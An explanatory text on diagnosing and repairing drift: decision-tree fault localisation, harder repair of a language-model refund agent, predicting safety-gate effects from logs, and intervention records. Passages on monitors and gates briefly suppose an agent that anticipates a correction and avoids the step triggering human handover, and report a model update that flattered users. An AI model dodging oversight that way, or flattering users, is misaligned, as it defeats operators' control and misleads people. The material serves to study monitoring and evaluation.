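A decision tree classifies a case through a series of tests, each at a node that sends the case down one branch or another. Engineers can see which nodes each case passed through, so decision trees are well suited to studying structural repair. Almog and Kalech (2023), in *Diagnosis for Post Concept Drift Decision Trees Repair*, argued that training a new tree after drift deals with the effects without explaining them, and proposed diagnosing the tree first.

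*Structural Drift Repair in Decision Trees via Bayesian Model-Based Diagnosis* (Zelinger and Kalech, 2026) extends this idea to drift that affects several nodes at once. An earlier method, APPETITE, could modify only one node. The newer method, BTAD, uses BARINEL, an algorithm from software debugging that compares which components each run used with whether the run failed. BARINEL ranks sets of possibly faulty components by probability.

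In an invented example, the first node of a tree sends 100 plain returns to the left and 100 damaged-goods claims to the right. After a change, the tree gets all the plain returns right and 30 of the claims wrong. If the first node were faulty, its errors should affect all 200 cases, and the best explanation would be a 15% error rate that happened to miss every plain return. If the right-hand node is faulty, a 30% error rate among the claims accounts for the whole pattern. The observed pattern is more than ten billion times as probable under the second explanation. BARINEL can also consider that both nodes are faulty, but that hypothesis has a lower initial probability, by a factor of 99 if each node has a 1% chance of being faulty.

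BTAD then removes the affected subtree and fits a new one to data from after the change. The new subtree can split on different variables, as long as the log records them, so this can repair structural drift as well as adjust numbers. For example, if the log records the number of lookups, a tree that predicts wrong refunds could add a split on whether lookups were repeated.

In Zelinger and Kalech's experiments, BTAD located faults and recovered accuracy better than APPETITE. Its accuracy was comparable to that of full retraining, but retraining requires the original training data and does not show where the drift occurred. BTAD needs only simple statistics for each node.

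### Why a language-model agent is harder to repair in parts

Fault localisation works in a tree because different cases take different paths, but in almost every session the refund agent reads the request, finds the order, decides and pays. Steps that occur in the same sessions have the same record of failures, so BARINEL could not tell them apart. It could single out a step that only some sessions use, such as a second lookup. Even then, the error may start in an earlier step. If the lookup tool returns another customer's order, the payment step looks faulty although it acted correctly on the data it received.

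The language model itself is even harder to divide. It uses largely the same weights for plain returns and damaged-goods claims, so engineers cannot replace only the part that handles claims. Fine-tuning the model on claims may also change how it handles returns. Jadhav and colleagues refitted the last layer of the monitor and did not change the robot's control model.

Engineers can still replace a tool or remove a line of the prompt and test what happens, as Anthropic did when it traced a 3% drop to its prompt. Testing one change at a time finds a part that does harm by itself, but it can miss parts that look harmless separately and do harm together. OpenAI suspected such a combination after an update made its model flatter users.

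The tree method carries over better to the operator's reliability model. That model is a chain of separate states, so the analyst can split the payment state, as described earlier, and keep the rest, though somebody still has to fix the lookup tool.

### What old logs can predict about a corrected agent

Before deploying a correction, the operator wants to know whether it will work. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu et al., 2026) examines how much an operator can learn about a changed agent from the current agent's logs. In its toy example, a monitor gives the four steps of a logged run risk scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.97 and 0.30. The current system allows every step. The operator is considering a gate that would stop the run before any step with a score above 0.94.

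For the first two steps, the old and new systems behave identically, so the log applies to both. The new gate would stop the run at the third step, and three questions then arise:

1. What does the stop cost? The log contains no stopped runs, so the operator has to decide how to count one, for example as an unfinished task.
2. Would the stop have prevented harm? If the harm occurred at the second step, the stop comes too late. If it occurred at the fourth, the stop prevents it. A log that records only whether the run caused harm cannot distinguish the two cases.
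3. What if the gate refuses the step but lets the agent try something else? The agent would then act in a situation that never occurs in the log, so the log can only set limits on the result.

The refund agent's repeated-lookup fault shows how wide those limits can be. In 10,000 logged sessions, 9,000 have a single lookup and 90 wrong payments, and 1,000 have a repeated lookup and 110 wrong payments. If the shop hands every repeated-lookup session to an employee, it can expect, based on the log, 90 wrong payments by the agent and 1,000 cases for employees. If the shop instead tells the agent to make a third lookup in those sessions, it can use the log to predict results only for the 9,000 single-lookup sessions. Any number of the other 1,000 could go wrong, so the overall failure rate could be between 0.9% and 10.9%.

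Both predictions depend on two assumptions. The first is invariance: everything the correction leaves unchanged keeps behaving as it did in the log. If the lookup tool becomes slower and 40% of sessions need a second lookup, employees will receive 4,000 cases instead of 1,000. A vendor who changes the model without renaming it also breaks this assumption. The second is that the agent does not anticipate the correction. If the agent learns from the new prompt that a second lookup leads to a handover, it may avoid that lookup and pay on incomplete data.

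The log alone is not enough to confirm either assumption, and a recent alarm makes invariance especially doubtful. Sessions from before the changepoint reflect the old conditions, and few sessions may follow it. If the cause is still changing, even the recent sessions may not reflect current conditions.

Zhao and colleagues tested their approach on a command-line agent in a sandbox. From 7,200 logged runs, they predicted how often the agent would cause harm under two gates that block risky steps but let it continue. They then restored saved copies of the sandbox from the points where each gate would first have intervened, and reran the agent from there.

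| | Gate 1 | Gate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm rate according to the log alone | 24.4% to 34.5% | 10.0% to 45.1% |
| Prediction with reruns | 27.9% | 15.8% |
| Live result | 28.8% | 16.5% |

The rule for approving a gate required a harm rate of at most 25% and enough successful tasks. The log alone was not enough to approve or reject either gate. Adding the reruns was enough to reject gate 1 and approve gate 2, which matched the live tests. With the log already available, the reruns used about half as many agent calls as a live test large enough to reach both decisions reliably.

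Replacing the language model is a much larger change than adding a gate. Given the logged inputs, a new model reproduced none of 99 logged runs, whereas the original model reproduced all of them. An operator replacing the model therefore has to test the new one from the start of each session. The logs also failed to predict the effect of announcing a gate in the prompt. With the announcement, the agent gave up in 181 of 400 runs, more often than the logs of runs without the announcement had implied.

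### Recording the intervention

Without good records, an operator will struggle to judge later whether a correction worked. *Structured Event Logging for Tracking Model Behavior Under Distributional Drift* proposes linking the log entries that record when drift was detected, how the operator intervened and what later monitoring found. Tests on prediction markets, electricity prices and weather forecasts indicated that such logs can help operators analyze drift and performance later. The tests did not show that operators who keep these logs make better corrections.

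For a repair to the refund agent's lookup tool, the record might look like this:

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Evidence and dates | Change probably began on 2 June, alarm on 16 June |
| Diagnosis | Second lookup sometimes returns another customer's order |
| Alternatives considered | Rollback rejected because the old tool no longer works with the courier's service |
| Exact change | Lookup tool 2.3 replaced by 2.4, with the same model, prompt and settings |
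| Sessions affected | Random half from 18 June, all from 2 July |
| Expected effect, written down beforehand | Wrong payments after a repeated lookup fall from 11% to 1% |
| Possible side effects | Slower replies, more cases for employees |
| Source of labels | Sampling rule, reviewers, dates of sign-off |
| Other changes | New courier tracking page on 25 June |

Each session's log should record the step at which any harm occurred, as well as the versions in use. In sandbox experiments, Zhao and colleagues used the timing of harm to certify that a gate that stops risky runs would keep the harm rate below 6.4%. The lowest limit they could certify without it was 15.9%.

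The random half matters because failures often decrease after an alarm even if nobody does anything. Suppose the true failure rate is 2%, but 20 of the 500 sessions checked one week fail by chance and set off a false alarm. The shop should expect about 10 failures the following week, so even a correction that does nothing will seem to have halved the rate. Comparing corrected and uncorrected sessions from the same week avoids this error. For a fault as costly as double refunds, the shop may reasonably correct every session and accept weaker evidence.

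The shop also has to choose which sessions to check. If it draws its 500 weekly checks at random, only about 25 in each half will include a repeated lookup, and the shop will need about four weeks to confirm a fall from 11% to 1% with reasonable confidence. If it draws them all from sessions with a repeated lookup, one week is enough. It should still check some of the other sessions, in case the new tool has made first lookups worse.
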